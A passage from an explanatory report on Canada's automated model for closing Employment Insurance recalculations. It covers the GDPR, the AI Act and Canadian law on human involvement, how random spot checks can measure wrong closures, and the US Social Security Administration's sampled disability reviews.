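Two of them describe the EI model closely. An agency can have adequate human input overall and still leave some people with none, as when officers handle the files predicted to change and the program closes the rest. An early automated step can also rule out an outcome before a human gets involved. An officer who would have raised the worker's benefit can't, because the worker's file isn't in the queue.

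The other three concern how to read the law. It is unclear which step in a chain counts as the decision, and whether an effect must actually happen to count as significant or need only be possible. Attention to the final step can also hide the importance of earlier ones. Mireille Hildebrandt, who reviewed the article for the legal journal Jotwell, thought this last complication was perhaps the most important. Binns and Veale doubted that courts and regulators could reach clear and consistent answers in many realistic cases.

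### The SCHUFA ruling

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) answered one of these questions two years later in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case about SCHUFA, a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay a loan. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the details secret. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

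The CJEU said Article 22 applies when there is a decision, it rests solely on automated processing, and it has a legal or similarly significant effect on the person. The judges read "decision" broadly enough to include the calculation of a score. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's calculation was automated, and a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The CJEU therefore held that when a score plays "a determining role" in whether a person gets credit, calculating it is a decision under Article 22.

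The judges rejected the argument that a score is only preparation for the bank's decision, because accepting it would leave a gap in the law. SCHUFA would not have to give the woman an explanation, since it had not decided anything, and the bank could not give her one, since it generally did not know how SCHUFA had produced the score.

The ruling supports the argument that triage can be a decision, but doesn't settle the matter for benefit reviews. Palmiotto points out that SCHUFA was clear-cut because the evidence showed that the bank exercised no discretion, and expects "determining role" to be harder to apply elsewhere. The EI model is an even clearer example of automation, because there is no bank between the prediction and the result. Its effect on the person is harder to establish, because most closures leave people with exactly the benefit they should have, whereas a refused loan is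 an obvious loss.

### What the law now asks of human involvement

The European and British rules do not bind a Canadian department handling Canadian claims, but they give an idea of how a similar system would fare elsewhere. They stand as follows in October 2026.

| Rule | What it asks | Would it reach a system that only closes reviews? |
|---|---|---|
| EU GDPR, Article 22 | No significant decision by machine alone, unless a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents; the person can then obtain human intervention and contest the result | Yes, if a closure has a legal or similarly significant effect |
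| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | Most such decisions are lawful, but the organisation must tell the person about them, hear their view, and offer human intervention and a way to contest | Yes, on the same condition |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee, override and stop them; organisations that use them must assign overseers with competence, training and authority | Probably, from 2 December 2027, if the system counts as high-risk |

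No rule in the table requires an officer to open every file. The AI Act comes closest to addressing Green's concerns, because it requires designers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias. But an agency could comply without publishing evidence that its overseers catch mistakes.

The condition on significant effects raises one of Binns and Veale's complications again. If only actual effects count, a closure is significant only when it is wrong, and an agency can't identify the wrong closures without recalculating the cases. Every closure qualifies if possible effects count. Palmiotto reports that, under the official guidelines, significance depends on whether a decision could significantly affect a person's circumstances or has a prolonged or permanent impact. A missing $300 may not meet that test, but the closure could still have a legal effect because it leaves an underpaid claimant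 without money owed under the benefit rules.

Article 22 may also cover closures that favour the claimant. Palmiotto cites Binns and Veale, who observe that the parallel EU law enforcement directive mentions "adverse" legal effects, whereas the GDPR does not. An automated closure that spared someone an overpayment debt could therefore fall under the same rules as one that denied them an increase.

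A European agency in the department's position would probably look for a law that authorised its closures. According to the CJEU, such a law must provide for sound statistical methods, steps to minimise errors, human intervention and a way for people to challenge the result. Spot checks and client-triggered reviews would partly meet these requirements. But the GDPR also entitles people to know that the automated decision-making exists and to receive meaningful information about its logic. The EI model's level I rating requires a general published explanation but no notice to clients.

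Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the old Article 22 and defines a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement". The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), confirms in *Does article 22 apply to our use of profiling tools?* that all the Act's data protection provisions are in force, though that document's headings still refer to the old article. The ICO's *What if Article 22 doesn’t apply to our processing?*, which was under review after the Act became law, says that an organisation with a human in its process must still follow the general data protection principles. An agency could not avoid those principles by having an officer approve closures in bulk.

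The AI Act's high-risk duties have been postponed to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026). The earlier date applies to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including systems that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for benefits or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. Although an agency could argue that a model that leaves benefits unchanged does none of these things, it seems to be covered, since a prediction of "no change" is also a prediction that the claimant isn't entitled to more. The Act exempts some preparatory tasks, but not when a system profiles people.

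### Fairness and reasons in Canada

Canadian courts have a more flexible rule, the common-law duty of fairness. In *Baker* (1999), the Supreme Court of Canada held that this duty applies when an administrative decision affects someone's rights, privileges or interests, and that it requires more when more is at stake. The duty sometimes requires written reasons, but the Court confirmed in *Vavilov* (2019) that not every decision needs them. The duty would probably require little for a small correction to an old claim.

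Whether the duty of fairness applies may depend on how final the closure is. In *Knight* (1990), the Court distinguished preliminary decisions, which generally don't trigger the duty, from more final ones, which may. The department could argue that triage is preliminary because it only sorts work, but a review that the program closes goes no further unless a spot check or the client reopens it.

If a court did require reasons, the department would have trouble providing them. In both assessments, it answered that the system cannot produce reasons for its decisions and that the audit trail cannot help generate a decision notice. An officer would have to recalculate the claim and write the explanation afterwards.

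The department's promise about inquiries could also matter in court, because under the doctrine of legitimate expectations, a public body that clearly promises a certain procedure may have to follow it. A client could point to the English text, and the department could answer that it promised less in the French one, so its commitment was never clear.

Reconsideration offers little help to someone who doesn't know about the closure. The *Employment Insurance Act* gives a claimant 30 days to request it, counted from the day the claimant learns of the decision. Without a letter, that period may never start, but nothing prompts the claimant to make a request.

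### How defenders can answer the claim about rights

The worker already received a decision when Service Canada calculated her benefit, and she could ask for a reconsideration at the time. A closure leaves that decision in place. Agencies also choose every day which files to open, and nobody expects a letter when an officer leaves a file unopened. If every such choice created a right to notice and reasons, officers would spend their time explaining why they had not yet opened files.

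This argument is persuasive about the order in which waiting cases are handled, but a closed case is no longer waiting. The original decision also can't settle a question that arose later, when the employer sent different figures.

The extra work that individual letters would create is a better argument. In the invented table of 1,000 recalculations, the department would have to write to 800 people. Suppose a quarter of them asked for a review, and people with a wrong closure were no more likely to ask than anyone else. Officers would do 200 recalculations on top of the 200 the model sends them now. They would correct 10 of the 40 wrong closures, but most of the reviews would only confirm that nothing had changed.

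A public notice telling clients they can ask for a recalculation would cost far less and give people most of what the critics want. But this compromise works only if people who lost money see the notice and act on it.

### Where the two sides part

Much of the disagreement depends on three factual questions. Favourable answers would make light safeguards much easier to defend, but they would not fully satisfy critics who argue from rights, who would want notice even from an accurate system.

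Defenders treat random spot checks as a running test of the model, which would show the department if closures became less reliable. Spot checks can reveal the wrong-closure rate only if officers check enough cases, recalculate each one fully, and reach the right answer when the model is wrong.

The department's promise helps only clients who ask when the program has wrongly closed their review, and Green expects many people to lack the knowledge or the means to ask.

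The department counts on officers who have the file in front of them to trust the employer's record and the rules over the model's prediction. Green expects officers to defer to the model too often and to override it in the wrong cases. If he is right, some wrong closures will go uncorrected even after a spot check or a client-requested review.

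## What a random spot check can and cannot show

Of the three safeguards, only spot checks could show how often the model wrongly closes cases, because they don't depend on anyone noticing a mistake. Without published spot-check results, the only available figure is the model's 90% accuracy, but a useless model could also be 90% accurate.

### Three meanings of 90%

In 2023 Employment and Social Development Canada wrote that the model identifies no-change claims "with an accuracy of 90%", and in 2024 that it does so "at a rate of 90%". Either phrase could describe several ratios, and which one is meant matters because only around 10% of recalculations change the benefit.

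The figure could be the model's overall accuracy, the share of all its predictions that are right. A program that closed every case would also be right 90% of the time, but it would miss every change. A useful model can have the same accuracy. Suppose that, out of 100,000 recalculations, a model finds 6,000 of the 10,000 real changes and also sends officers 6,000 claims that don't change. It makes 10,000 mistakes (4,000 missed changes and 6,000 unnecessary referrals), so its accuracy is 90%, but only 4,000 of its 88,000 closures, or 4.5%, are wrong.

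The figure could also be the share of closures that are right. In that case, 10% of closures are wrong, the same as the base rate, and the department could do just as well by closing files at random. The files it sent to officers would be no more likely to change than the ones it closed. Both published figures are round numbers, so the model might still do slightly better than chance.

The 2024 wording best fits another meaning, the share of unchanged claims that the model recognises. On this reading, the model closes 81,000 of the 90,000 unchanged claims and sends the other 9,000 to officers. The figure then gives no information about the 10,000 claims that should change, so the wrong-closure rate depends on how many of those the model detects:

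| Detection rate | Wrong closures | All closures | Wrong-closure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1,000 | 82,000 | 1.2% |
| 60% | 4,000 | 85,000 | 4.7% |
| 30% | 7,000 | 88,000 | 8.0% |
| 10% | 9,000 | 90,000 | 10.0% |

The base rate also matters. If 20% of claims should change, a model with a 60% detection rate makes 8,000 wrong closures out of 80,000, or 10%. The department gave its estimate of around 10% only for the original backlog. It repeated the 90% figure for the continuing system, but that system covers different claims, so the department may have carried the figure over.

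The examples below use the 60% row, with 85,000 closures and 15,000 claims in the officers' queue.

### What officers' ordinary work leaves out

Officers can only learn whether a benefit should change by recalculating the claim. In the example, they recalculate 15,000 claims that the model predicted would change and find 6,000 real changes. The department learns that 40% of predicted changes are real, but it learns nothing about the 85,000 closures.

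Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because an earlier decision determines which outcomes anyone sees. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces the term in machine learning to Lakkaraju and colleagues in 2017. Medical researchers have known about a similar problem since at least 1983. If doctors give a definitive test only to patients they select, their estimate of a cheaper test's accuracy can be wrong.

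Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) warn in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* that accuracy figures based only on observed outcomes may be too high where accuracy matters most. For example, a court sees whether a defendant misbehaves before trial only if it grants bail. They add that a regulator could therefore wrongly conclude that a system has the "appropriate" accuracy the EU AI Act requires.

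The department could instead subtract the number of changes officers found from the number of claims that should change, but the result depends heavily on the base rate. If 10% of 100,000 claims should change and officers found 6,000 changes, the model missed 4,000. If the true rate is 8%, the model missed 2,000, and if it is 12%, the model missed 6,000. Both rates are compatible with "around 10%", but the higher one implies three times as many wrong closures.

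Testing the model on old recalculations would be better. The department presumably trained it on claims that officers had already recalculated, and could have set some of those aside for the test. This would fill in all four cells of the table of outcomes, but only for past claims. Once the system is running, new outcomes come mainly from the queue, so a retrained model would learn mostly from claims that an earlier version had flagged. Insurers have a similar problem with fraud. According to *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025), investigating only the most suspicious claims can lead an insurer to learn the wrong signs of fraud, and some randomness in the selection helps.

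A random sample of the closures supplies the missing outcomes, but the department has to keep them separate from the queue's results or weight them. Suppose officers check 1% of the closures, or 850 files, and find 40 errors. Adding these to the queue's results gives 6,040 changes in 15,850 recalculations, which would put the base rate at 38% when it is really 10%. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) shows that a plain average of audited cases can be biased in this way when auditors concentrate on high-scoring cases, and more audits of the same kind don't remove the bias. Weighting corrects it by counting each checked closure as 100 closures, because each had a 1 in 100 chance of selection, so the 40 errors become 4,000.

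### How much a few hundred checks can tell

If officers recalculated 400 randomly chosen closures and found 40 wrong, they would estimate that 10% of all closures were wrong, with a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 13%. If they drew many such samples and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

The usual approximation for the interval is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed rate and n is the number of checks. Here that is 0.10 ± 0.03. The number of closures barely affects the interval as long as it is much larger than the sample, so 400 checks give about the same precision for 850,000 closures as for 85,000.

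If the true error rate were 4.7%, officers would expect to find about 19 errors in 400 checks, and the interval would run from about 3% to 7%. That would show that the model does better than closing files at random, provided the base rate is 10%. Halving the width of the interval would take four times as many checks.

The approximation fails when officers find no errors, because it gives an interval of zero width. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench*, a paper about small medical trials, gives an exact upper limit for this case of 1 − 0.05^(1/n) at 95% confidence. For 300 checks without an error, the limit is about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of checks gives nearly the same answer. At that limit, about 850 of the 85,000 closures would be wrong even though the check found no errors.

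### Small groups and large sums

A low overall error rate can hide a high rate in a small group. Suppose 5% of the closed claims belong to people who had several employers. A random sample of 400 closed claims would include about 20 of theirs. Even if officers found no errors in those 20, the group's true error rate could be as high as 14%, which is higher than the 10% expected from closing files at random in a group with the usual base rate.

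The remedy is to sample each group separately. Suppose officers check 200 of the 5,000 closures for people with several employers and 200 of the other 80,000. They find 30 errors in the small group, or 15%, and eight in the large one, or 4%. The plain average of 9.5% would be too high because the small group is overrepresented in the sample. Applying each rate to its whole group gives about 750 and 3,200 wrong closures, or 4.6% overall.

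*Who Is the Regression About?* (2026), a paper on auditing labels that an AI assigns to data, gives a rule for dividing further checks among groups. If the first n checks in a group find no errors, the rule is to assume an error rate of 3/n instead of zero. Assuming zero would direct checks away from the groups whose error rate is still unknown. In one of the paper's tests, a first round of 400 records found only four missed cases, too few to decide where to look next.

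Employment and Social Development Canada reported in both of its assessments that it had a documented process for testing its data for bias but had not made that process public. It had not analysed the data using Gender-based Analysis Plus, the federal government's method for examining how a measure affects different groups of people. Sampling by group would therefore provide evidence that is missing from the public record.

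The department should also sample by the money at stake, because a few people may lose most of it. Suppose again that nine in ten missed increases are worth $300 and the tenth is worth $6,300. If a spot check finds 20 missed increases, there is about a one in eight chance that none of them is worth $6,300. Officers would then put the average loss at $300, a third of the true figure. The department could reduce this risk by checking more of the closures in which the employer's new figures differ most from the old ones, and weighting the results as before.

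### A system that keeps running

A single sample shows how the model performed on one set of closures. Performance on new claims may drift as employers, benefit rules or the model change. Spreading the checks over the year helps to detect this drift but makes each sample smaller. An agency that did 400 checks a year would do about 33 a month, and a month without errors would show only that the error rate was probably below 9%.

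Frequent testing raises the chance of a false alarm. If an agency tests each month's sample separately and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm each time, it has a 46% chance of at least one in a year. A confidence sequence avoids this problem. It is a series of confidence intervals that remains valid however often the agency checks the results.

*Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) audits data labels with confidence sequences. It uses predictions to choose most of the checks and picks 30% at random. When the researchers persistently reversed the predictions, the intervals remained valid, but the bad predictions wasted checks, and only 65 of 100 simulated audits reached the intended precision within budget.

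Spot checks can also control how many cases a system closes. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for AI systems that give a confidence score with each decision. An expert reviews every decision below a confidence threshold and a small random share of those above it. In the EI program, the score could be the share of the random forest's trees that vote for "no change".

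When a spot check finds an error, the threshold rises and more cases go to the expert. When the expert finds an error in a case below the threshold, the threshold falls a little, because the system had already sent that case to a person. An error found by a spot check moves the threshold much further because it represents many others that nobody reviewed. If the agency spot-checks 1% of cases and wants to miss at most 40% of real changes, a spot-check error moves the threshold about 150 times as far as an error found by the expert.

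Gibbs and colleagues prove that the share of missed errors settles close to the target, even if the model or the cases change over time. The guarantee is weak when errors are rare. With 1% spot checks, the gap from the target that their formula allows includes a term equal to 100 divided by the number of real changes, which is one percentage point for 10,000 changes but 50 points for 200. They also assume that the expert is always right, whereas officers make mistakes.

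### The elusion test

Lawyers use a similar check, called an elusion test, in large lawsuits, where each side may have to hand over the relevant documents among millions. Software often ranks the files so that people read only those most likely to be relevant. *There Is No One-Size-Fits-All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR Validation*, from ACEDS, an association for specialists in electronic evidence, explains that an elusion test is a random sample of the documents that nobody plans to read or hand over. The share of relevant documents in the sample corresponds to the wrong-closure rate. The test is popular partly because relevant documents may be so rare that a sample of the whole collection would contain too few to be useful.

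Lawyers also want to know their recall, the share of all relevant documents that they found, which corresponds to the detection rate. An elusion test alone can badly overestimate recall, as an invented example in ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* shows. Reviewers read one million of five million documents and mark 250,000 as relevant. A sample of the four million unread documents suggests that 2% of them, or 80,000, are also relevant. Recall therefore appears to be 250,000 out of 330,000, or 76%.

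This calculation assumes that the reviewers judged every document correctly. In the example, samples of the documents they read show that only 225,000 of those they marked relevant really are, and that they wrongly rejected another 300,000. True recall is 225,000 out of 605,000, or 37%.

The ACEDS article also describes a June 2026 study by the law firm Redgrave in which an elusion sample gave a recall of 100%, while an expert's blind review of a random sample of the whole collection gave 64%. The elusion sample had correctly found nothing relevant among the discarded documents, but the missing relevant documents were among those that human reviewers had read and rejected. Judges in the Uber and Insulin Pricing cases had already refused to accept an elusion test alone and had ordered samples of all three groups of documents. Douglas Forrest, who wrote the article, has an interest in stricter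 tests because he works for an e-discovery company and has advised plaintiffs' lawyers in both cases, but his arithmetic is sound.

An EI detection rate calculated from spot checks would have the same weakness. With 40 errors in 850 checks, the wrong-closure rate is probably between 3.5% and 6.3%, which means about 3,000 to 5,300 missed changes. Officers found 6,000 changes in the queue, so the detection rate would be between 53% and 67%. But this leaves out any changes that officers overlooked in the queue. If they overlooked 1,000, claimants received 6,000 of the 11,000 corrections they should have had, or 55%. The department should therefore have a second officer recheck a sample of the queue as well.

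### When the reviewer is wrong

An officer doing a spot check may also overlook a wrong closure or call a correct one wrong. The officer's sensitivity is the share of wrong closures they recognise, and their specificity is the share of correct closures they confirm.

If the department knows both, it can correct the observed rate with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

corrected rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

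Suppose officers report 60 errors in 1,000 checks, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 97%. The corrected error rate is 0.03 / 0.77, or 3.9%. About 29 of the 60 reported errors were false alarms, and the officers missed about eight real errors.

The corrected rate depends heavily on specificity, because most closures are correct and even a low false-alarm rate among them produces many false alarms. The corrected rate rises to 6.3% if specificity is 99% and falls to 1.3% if it is 95%. At 93% the result is negative, so the assumed rates can't all be right. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), a study of police crash reports, warns that when an event is very rare, uncertainty about specificity outweighs every other source of error.

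In a health survey example from *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026), 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. Correcting for the test's errors reduced this to 2.4%, but the standard error was 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate. Much of the uncertainty came from the estimate of the test's specificity, which was based on only 32 people known not to have HIV.

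The department would therefore need a good measurement of its own reviewers' accuracy. It could give them several hundred files for which a panel of senior officers had already agreed on the answer, without telling them which files these were. Using error rates measured elsewhere is risky. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), a study of language models that grade other models' answers, found that reusing one model's error rates to correct another's score could make the worse model look better. The published 81% for EI staff accuracy would not work as a specificity, since it covers different work and would turn the 6% in the example into a negative rate.

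The formula is unreliable when the check is poor. Its denominator shrinks as reviewers get closer to guessing, so small mistakes in the inputs have large effects on the result. If reviewers recognise only one wrong closure in five, finding no errors in 300 checks leaves a wrong-closure rate of up to 5% possible, compared with 1% if they recognised every one. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of an automated checker about this weak, concludes that a reported error rate near zero reveals almost nothing about the true rate. It therefore matters whether a spot check is a full recalculation or a quick look at the file.

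### Hiding the prediction

An officer who knows that the model predicted no change may be less likely to find one, which is a form of automation bias. If this knowledge reduced officers' sensitivity from 80% to 50%, and they never raised a false alarm, they would report a true rate of 4.7% as 2.4% instead of 3.8%. The model would then look more accurate even though its predictions had not changed.

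Removing the prediction from the screen would not be enough if officers did spot checks as a separate task, because they would know that the model had marked every file they received for closure. Forrest lists the same problem as a possible cause of bad recall estimates, since reviewers who check an elusion sample know that somebody has already judged every document irrelevant. The department could avoid this by mixing the sampled files into the ordinary queue without a label, so that officers could not tell a predicted no-change case from a predicted increase.

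*Unbiased Validation of Technology-Assisted Review for eDiscovery* (Cormack, Grossman and colleagues, 2024) made blind assessment part of the review process in this way. It treats a recall estimate as valid only if it comes from judgements independent of the process under test. *TREC 2016 Total Recall Track Overview* (Grossman, Cormack and Roegiest, 2017) found that such judgements allow a fair comparison between methods even when the assessors make mistakes. Independent judgements would therefore help the department compare two versions of the model, but a reliable wrong-closure rate would still need the correction for reviewer error.

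Even blind reviewers may not be fully independent. Engstrom and Ho (2020), in *Algorithmic Accountability in the Administrative State*, a study of AI in US federal agencies, point out that staff who work with a system for a long time may learn to look only for the problems it flags. They recommend including people with substantial experience from before the agency began using the system. Reviewers may also have a stake in the result. Some may fear for their jobs and search unusually hard for errors, while others may like the system and go easy on it. Engstrom and Ho think that review in teams makes such bias less likely.

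### Keeping some cases for officers

Engstrom and Ho propose a broader test called prospective benchmarking. When an agency adopts an AI tool, it keeps a random set of cases in the conventional human process and compares the results. For instance, the US Social Security Administration uses software called Insight to flag possible problems in decisions, and could switch it off for a random set of cases.

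In the EI program, the department would draw the sample from all incoming recalculations before the model sorts them. Officers would recalculate each claim as usual, and nobody would see the model's prediction until they had finished. With 1,000 claims and the rates in the example, officers would find about 100 real changes. The model would have closed 850 of the claims, 40 of them wrongly.

This sample would fill in all four cells of the table. It would give a base rate for current claims, a wrong-closure rate and a detection rate, without the selection problem that affects the queue. The detection rate would be the least precise, because it depends on only 100 changes. If the model caught 60 of them, the interval would run from about 50% to 70%. Blinding would also be easier, since the sample would contain claims of every kind.

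The spot check adds about 850 recalculations that the model would otherwise have avoided, or about 0.3% of the 300,000 work items handled each year. Engstrom and Ho add that regular human review would preserve the staff's expertise, which matters in a job that takes up to two years to learn.

Engstrom and Ho contrast their benchmarking proposal with impact assessments, citing Canada's Directive as an example. In an assessment, an agency usually has to predict a system's effects before there is evidence of how it works in practice, whereas a benchmark measures some of those effects afterwards. Engstrom and Ho leave open how large the sample should be, how often an agency should repeat the benchmark, and who should decide to revise or withdraw a tool that does badly. They also doubt that agencies will volunteer to run benchmarks, because agencies have more reason to advertise a success than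 to look for a failure.

### When to reopen a batch

A random spot check can give the department a fairly precise estimate of how many closures are wrong, but it corrects only the errors in the sample. If officers check 1% of the 85,000 closures, they find and correct about 40 of the 4,000 wrong ones. The other 3,960 people still have the wrong benefit. Checking 10% would correct about 10% of the errors, at ten times the cost.

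Spot checks protect claimants whose cases were not checked only if a bad result leads to further action. The simplest arrangement is to set a maximum error rate before anyone sees the results and have the department reopen the whole batch if the rate is higher. Choosing the maximum afterwards would let managers decide that whatever rate they found was acceptable.

Public health officials make a similar decision when they declare that a region has nearly eliminated a disease. *Verifying Elimination Programs with a Special Emphasis on Cysticercosis Endpoints* gives a formula for the highest number of positive tests at which officials can still be highly confident that the true rate is below a target. With 850 spot checks, a target of 5% and 95% confidence, the formula allows about 33 errors if reviewers are always right. If reviewers catch 80% of wrong decisions and correctly clear 97% of right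 ones, it allows about 46 reported errors, because some will be false alarms.

This rule places the burden of proof on the agency, as Green would want. A model with a true error rate of 4.7% would usually fail it, since officers would find 40 errors on average. The opposite rule would reopen a batch only if officers found more than about 53 errors, enough to show with the same confidence that the rate was above 5%. If they find between 34 and 53, the sample can't show with that confidence whether the rate is above or below 5%, and the choice of rule decides whether claimants or the department bear the risk. More checks would narrow this range.

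Reopening every closure would mean doing the 85,000 recalculations that the model was supposed to save. The department could instead reopen only the groups with the most errors. In the example, recalculating the 5,000 closures for people with several employers would correct about 750 errors, or 19% of the total, with 6% of the work. The audit trail should make this practical, since it records every closure.

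## What random checks of low-risk cases found in other programmes

The US Social Security Administration (SSA), which pays disability benefits, has been checking some of its low-risk cases at random since the early 1990s. A statistical model selects people who are unlikely to have recovered, and SSA sends them a questionnaire instead of reviewing their medical condition. SSA still gives a random sample of them the full medical review. In a trial before SSA adopted this system, 3% of the people who said their health had got worse no longer qualified. Later samples were much larger, but SSA officials described the results to auditors only in general terms.

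In Britain, the published results for a fraud model mostly concern the opposite mistake, which is flagging people who have done nothing wrong.

### A questionnaire in place of a medical review

SSA runs two disability programs. Disability Insurance (DI) covers people who have paid into the system through work, and Supplemental Security Income (SSI) covers people with little income. The law requires SSA to check periodically whether most DI beneficiaries and some SSI recipients are still disabled. In a full review, a local office interviews the person. A state agency then collects medical records, arranges an examination if the records aren't enough, and decides whether benefits continue.

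The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has examined these reviews repeatedly. According to GAO's *Continuing Disability Review Process* (1994), a full review cost about $1,000, and only about 6% of reviews ended benefits after appeals. New applications were also rising, and from 1987 SSA did fewer than half of the more than two million reviews it thought the law required. The EI program had much the same problem thirty years later.

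SSA's model scores people on factors such as age, type of impairment, time on benefits, earlier reviews and reported earnings. In general, people with high scores get a full review and people with low scores get the questionnaire, which SSA calls a mailer. It asks about their health, treatment and recent work. If the answers suggest an improvement, SSA may order a full review. Otherwise it puts off the next review, now for up to seven years.

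Like the EI program, SSA uses a prediction that nothing has changed in place of a review. But SSA asks the person first and expects to return to the file. When it misses an improvement, someone keeps a benefit they no longer qualify for, whereas a wrong EI closure can leave a person underpaid. SSA's experience therefore helps in judging how an agency can look for missed changes, but it doesn't show how many people are owed money.

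### A trial with full reviews for everyone

In September 1991, SSA began testing the mailer in 25 states. It used its records to divide DI beneficiaries into the 30% most likely to have improved, the next 30%, and the 40% least likely. It then sent seven questions to 10,000 people and gave them full reviews regardless of their answers.

Over 600 people said their health was better, and the reviews showed that 33% of them, roughly 200 people, could come off benefits. About 2,700 said their health was worse, and 3% of them, roughly 80 people, could also come off benefits. SSA would have missed those 80 if it had relied on this one answer and not reviewed anyone who said their health was worse. The 95% confidence interval for the 3% is about 2.4% to 3.6%, provided SSA chose the participants at random, which is unclear from GAO's account.

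The 3% is a rate of missed changes. The 33% means that two-thirds of the people who answered "better" still qualified, so reviewing them would be needless. At the time, ordinary reviews ended benefits in about 10% of cases at first and 6% after appeals, so people who said they were worse were less likely than average to have improved, but some of them had.

SSA planned to combine the answers with the model's score and concluded that the combination predicted the results of full reviews well. GAO reports the rates only by answer, so the error rate among people with both a low score and reassuring answers is unknown, though it may well have been below 3%.

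Because everyone in the trial got a full review, SSA could count both the improvements it would have missed and the reviews it would have done needlessly, which is often not possible with checks on a running system. At $1,000 each, 10,000 reviews would have cost about $10 million. The trial comes close to the evidence that Green wants agencies to produce before they launch a system, although it tested the questionnaire and the scores more than the staff who would use them.

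### The price of learning

SSA started using the mailer in earnest in May 1993. It could have sent 69,000 mailers, all to people in the high category, and expected to save $472 million by removing ineligible people. Instead it sent about 92,000 across all three categories, with expected savings of $432 million, partly so that staff would learn from the experience. SSA also counted every completed mailer as a review, so the larger mailing helped it report more reviews.

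It then randomly selected groups of people, which it called integrity samples, for a full review regardless of their answers. The last column is derived from the other two.

| Model's category | Mailers sent | Share chosen for full review | Full reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| High chance of improvement | 54,000 | 10% | 5,400 |
| Medium | 10,000 | 100% | 10,000 |
| Low | 28,000 | 1% | 280 |

People in the low category most resemble the cases predicted not to change, and they got the fewest checks. If 3% of them had improved, SSA would have expected to find about eight such cases in 280 reviews, giving an interval of about 1% to 5% for the improvement rate. That range is narrow enough to rule out a very bad error rate but too wide to distinguish a good one from a mediocre one.

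The 28,000 people also had the lowest scores of the 266,000 in the low category. A good result for them would not have shown that SSA could safely leave the other 238,000 alone. An EI spot check would have the same limitation if staff sampled only the closures with the highest model confidence.

The samples in the high category were less informative than their size suggests. SSA drew them without regard to the answers, so they included people it would have reviewed anyway. It referred about 60% of the first 84,000 respondents for a full review. Only reviews of people it would otherwise have left alone could show how often it missed an improvement.

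SSA reviewed everyone in the medium category because they were the hardest for the model to classify and staff had the most discretion over them. The reviews were unfinished in April 1994. By the time GAO published its report that June, SSA had abolished the category and moved everyone in it to high or low. GAO doesn't say whether early results prompted this.

GAO's *Social Security Disability* (1996) found that SSA's formulas were still less accurate for the middle group after it was renamed. This group made up most of the people SSA scored, but SSA chose none of them for mailers or full reviews. It expected mailers to lead to more full reviews than it could afford, and it thought full reviews for the whole group would be wasteful.

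### People the model never scored

In 1996 about 4.3 million people were due or overdue for a review, and SSA scored only about half of them. It left out people aged 59 and over, people whose impairments it considered permanent, children, and some relatives of insured workers. SSA thought reviewing these groups, apart from the children, wasn't worth the cost. A random sample of the people scored could not reveal mistakes about the groups left out.

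In 1994 GAO urged SSA to concentrate on the beneficiaries most likely to have improved. Its 1996 report kept that advice but added full reviews for a random sample of everyone else and regular contact with the rest. GAO argued that if SSA stopped reviewing everyone periodically, it needed another way to ensure no group went entirely unchecked.

The SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Full Medical Continuing Disability Reviews* (2010) estimated that a backlog of 1.5 million overdue full reviews led to between $1.3 billion and $2.6 billion in avoidable payments from 2005 to 2010. The range is wide because the inspector general did not know what share of these reviews would end benefits and assumed 6% to 12%. Full reviews of a random sample of the backlog could have measured that share. If 9% of the sampled reviews had ended benefits, a sample of 1,000 would have given an interval of about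 7% to 11%, and a sample of 10,000 would have narrowed it to between 8.4% and 9.6%.

The inspector general also recommended that SSA tell Congress each year why it had not done all the reviews and what that cost. SSA disagreed, saying its annual report took so long to prepare that the information would be of little use.

### Sixty thousand checks a year

SSA's checks eventually grew to about 60,000 full reviews a year, according to GAO's *Social Security Disability* (2016). SSA uses a stratified random sample, drawn separately from different groups, and compares the improvement its models predicted with what the reviews found. At the 2013 cost of $1,031 per full review, a sample this size would cost about $62 million. It would have been 14% of the roughly 429,000 full reviews SSA completed that year.

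Such a sample can reveal missed improvements only if it includes people with low scores. GAO treats validation and a high score as separate reasons for selecting a case, which suggests that the sample includes such people.

SSA had five models for different groups of beneficiaries. If it divided the sample equally, each model would get 12,000 checks, enough to estimate an error rate of 5% to within 0.4 percentage points. SSA officials told GAO that accuracy had "not degraded substantially in recent years". GAO reports no rate of missed improvements, so readers can't tell how accurate the models were to begin with or how much decline the officials would have considered substantial.

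The checks also did not lead SSA to update the models. SSA (2012) told Congress that it re-estimated them periodically and monitored them continuously. Four years later, GAO found that SSA had not updated them since 2007, although the contractor who did that update had expected SSA to repeat it at least every three years. The 2007 update had allowed SSA to handle over 25,000 more cases by mailer, potentially saving more than $20 million.

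GAO saw reason to update SSA's models, even if they still worked, because conditions had changed. SSA had revised its codes for cancer in 2015 to reflect new diagnoses and treatments, and the models could use these codes. The population on disability benefits had also grown and aged. In December 2015 SSA officials said they were re-estimating the models, but they had not documented the work or planned to do it regularly.

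### How a success rate can mislead

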